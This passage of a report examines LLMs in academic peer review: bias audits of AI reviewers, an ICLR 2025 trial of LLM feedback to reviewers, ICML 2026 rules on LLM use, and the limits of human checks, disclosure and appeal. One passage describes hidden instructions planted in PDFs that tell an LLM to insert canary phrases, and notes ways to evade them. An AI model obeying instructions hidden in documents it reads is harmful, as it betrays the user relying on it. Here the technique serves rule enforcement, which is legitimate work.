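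**Links from each criticism to its source** help people detect invented faults. Arous and colleagues showed 27 area chairs a sketch of a tool that highlights the passage a comment refers to and displays the authors' reply beside it. Twelve thought it would save time, but several worried that it might link to the wrong passage. Links work less well when a criticism is about something missing from the paper, such as error bars, because there is no passage to link to and the area chair still has to search for them. Links also can't reveal a criticism that the pipeline has dropped.

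### An audit protocol

Operators who have applied these measures still need to find out whether their system treats people equally. The experiments on author names and AI-use statements suggest a procedure that a conference can apply to its own system:

1. **Swap one attribute.** Take real papers and change only the university, the name or the disclosure. Leysen and colleagues replaced the text of the AI-use section within its original space, so that nothing else on the page moved. Use several wordings, because details matter. Compared with a statement of no AI use, the expected rating from the decision model Jev fell by 0.73 points when the statement named ChatGPT as the agent that ran the experiments, but by about 0.3 when it named Claude or Gemini.
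2. **Run every version repeatedly.** Include repeat reviews of the unchanged paper to measure ordinary variation. Two reviews of the same version differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the AI reviewer and on whether it wrote a review before rating.
3. **Compare soft ratings.** Calculate the difference for each paper, then average over papers. If the system does not provide probabilities, the average of many repeated ratings is a rough substitute. With several attributes or models, apply a correction for multiple tests.
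4. **Count changed decisions.** Apply the conference's real decision rule, and subtract the decisions that change when the same version gets a second review.
5. **Repeat the audit after every update** to the model, the prompts or any stage of the pipeline.

The fourth step matters because the average change in rating poorly predicts the effect on rejections. When the models gave only a rating, the statement about an AI agent lowered papers' ratings by more than twice as many points with Gemini 4 Argon as with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yet in the simulated conference, it led to the rejection of an additional 16% of accepted papers with Argon and 18% with Sonnet.

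The number of papers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs roughly

n = (2.8 · s / d)²

papers, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions. If s is 0.5 points and d is 0.1, this gives 196 papers. Reviewing 200 papers in two versions five times each takes 2,000 reviews. Leysen and colleagues' reviews cost about 6 cents each, so such an audit would cost roughly $120 at the same prices. A staged system makes more calls per paper and costs more.

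To test a decomposed pipeline for bias, operators have to change the input to the first stage and measure the effect on the final output. If that output has no rating, they can track a planted point instead. For example, they could insert the same serious objection into a review, once in fluent English and once in clumsy but clear English, and count how often each version reaches the meta-review.

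An audit finds only the biases it tests for. It also cannot show that a verdict is right, since a system passes if it gives two versions of a paper the same wrong rating.

### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

An LLM can also help reviewers improve their reviews before the authors see them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025. The system targeted vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It used five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet: two wrote suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked feedback that was unhelpful or merely repeated the reviewer's comment.

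The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews needed none. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

| Outcome | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 26.6% (of those who received feedback) | 9.4% |
| Average increase in review length | 21 words | 7 words |
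| Average length of the authors' reply | 855 words | 807 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The first three results suggest that the feedback made reviewers and authors somewhat more engaged. The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 percentage points lower with feedback to 3.3 points higher.

Two AI researchers preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 comparisons, without knowing which version was which. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews where the reviewers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this figure does not describe the average review. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $10,000 in total.

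Most of the suggestions concerned vague comments. The system could point out a reviewer's misunderstanding only if it quoted the passage of the paper that proved the reviewer wrong. This guarded against invented corrections but made corrections rare. The trial's results do not include a separate effect on unprofessional remarks, and the trial did not test whether reviewers treated authors more equally.

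### Rules on LLM use at ICML 2026

At ICML 2026, Dudík and colleagues tested whether rules on LLM use affect the outcome of peer review. They compared a complete ban with a policy that let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers moved a random tenth to the ban.

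| Outcome | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the limited-use policy, but about half of that difference disappeared after accounting for length. A second comparison used 940 papers reviewed by people randomly assigned to each policy. The scores differed by 0.002 points, and the area chairs' ratings did not differ noticeably.

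The trial compared rules that many reviewers broke, so this does not prove that LLM use has no effect. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector classified 48% as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% under the limited-use policy. The ban therefore changed what reviewers did, but far less than full compliance would have. Papers under the limited-use policy could also have some reviewers who were under the ban, which made the two groups of papers more alike.

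The averages can also hide unequal effects. If LLM use raised the scores of polished papers and lowered those of clumsily written ones by the same amount, the average would not change.

In a later survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using an LLM. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 16.2% had an LLM draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said the limits were unclear. The survey was voluntary and excluded people the organisers had caught breaking the rules, so the true rates may differ.

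The organisers enforced the ban with hidden instructions in each PDF, which told an LLM to include two random phrases in its output. They flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban and rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers. The estimated chance of even one false alarm among all these reviews was 1 in 10,000. But the method worked only if a reviewer uploaded the file, the model followed the instructions and both phrases remained in the review. Some respondents thought that newer models and careful reviewers could already evade it. Many suggested holding reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews instead of policing their tools.

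### When human checking fails

Most proposals for safe use rely on a person to check the LLM's work. This check fails when the person lacks the time or information to find a mistake, or has already adopted the LLM's assessment.

The person checking may also be using an LLM. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the ICML survey, 47% had used one for their duties. Of the 72 who described how they used it, 46% had combined the reviewers' opinions with it, which is the step where a lone objection can disappear. ICML had given area chairs no specific guidance on LLM use.

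About 84% of reviewers who used LLMs said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. But about one in six did not claim to stand behind every substantive point in their review, and one reviewer said an LLM may have led them to change their final judgement. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

The area chairs whom Arous and colleagues interviewed in 2023 suggested ways to make people check generated summaries more actively. One was to require area chairs to edit a summary before using it. Another was to have the reviewers confirm that the summary represents their arguments correctly. This confirmation would catch some omissions, but 22 of the 27 area chairs said that reviewers often stop participating after submitting their reviews.

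Some of the area chairs also liked the idea of an automatic score for each review's clarity, consistency and tone, which they could use to weight the reviews. Others feared that errors in the scores would unfairly discount some reviewers. For instance, a reviewer who writes bluntly in a second language might get a low score for tone despite being right about the paper.

Arous and colleagues propose hiding AI-generated content until the area chair has formed an initial opinion. This would limit the summary's influence on that opinion, but area chairs would have to read the reviews first, so the summary would save them much less time.

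### Disclosure and appeal

Authors cannot challenge an automated judgement they do not know about. A conference or shopping site could therefore disclose which texts an LLM wrote, which model version wrote them and whether a person checked them. For a meta-review, it could also publish the intermediate outputs, so that authors could see, for example, that a serious objection came from only one reviewer.

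In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported some form of trial with fully automated, clearly labelled reviews alongside human ones, and 30% opposed it. Labelling alone does not correct bias or errors in a review, and area chairs may give a labelled review too little weight even when it is right.

Disclosing that text was generated has a practical use if authors can appeal. They would point to a specific error, and someone who had not relied on the generated text would check that text against the paper and the original reviews. Running the same model again would be a poor substitute because it may repeat the mistake. Similarly, sellers should be able to report a product summary that describes a defect fixed years ago, and buyers should be able to report one that omits a danger.

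Appeals take time. ICML 2026 rejected 18,109 papers, a count that includes withdrawals. If 5% of these papers led to appeals and each appeal took an hour, the conference would need about 900 hours, or roughly half an hour from each of its 1,728 area chairs. Appeals could also create a new inequality, because experienced authors may be more willing than newcomers to challenge a decision. Conferences therefore still need regular audits, which can reveal unfairness that nobody reports.

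### Which measure addresses which problem

In the last column, "no" means none of the studies discussed here tested the measure on generated reviews or meta-reviews of papers, though other studies may have.

| Measure | Bias or harm it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Tested on generated reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove names and universities | Prestige, gender, nationality | Papers the model recognises; biases about content | Yes, in audits that added or changed names |
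| Withhold AI-use statements | Penalty for disclosure | Mentions of AI elsewhere in the paper | Partly: researchers changed the statement but did not remove it |
| Stricter instructions | Inflated ratings | Poor ranking of papers | Yes |
| Reference papers in the prompt | Inflated and bunched ratings | Generosity to weak papers | Yes |
| Definition of fairness, temperature, length | Underrepresented groups in summaries | Whether criticism is correct; text quality may suffer | No, only on tweets and business reviews |
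| Preference training (FairPO) | Persistent bias towards one group | Imbalance in single summaries; whether criticism is correct | No, only on product reviews and tweets |
| Coverage checks | Omitted opinions and warnings | Whether an opinion is correct | No |
| Filters for abusive language | Insults and open prejudice | Polite false charges; unequal treatment | In use at AAAI-26 |
| Links to sources | Invented criticism | Omissions | No, area chairs saw only sketches |
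| Counterfactual audits | Any attribute the audit changes | Attributes nobody tests; wrong but equal verdicts | Yes |
| LLM feedback to reviewers | Vague or unprofessional comments | Bias in ratings and decisions | No, only on reviews that people submitted |
| Limits on reviewers' LLM use | Reliance on a model's judgement | Hidden use; human bias | No, only on reviews that people submitted |
| Human checks, disclosure and appeal | Errors that people can see and challenge | Errors nobody notices | No |
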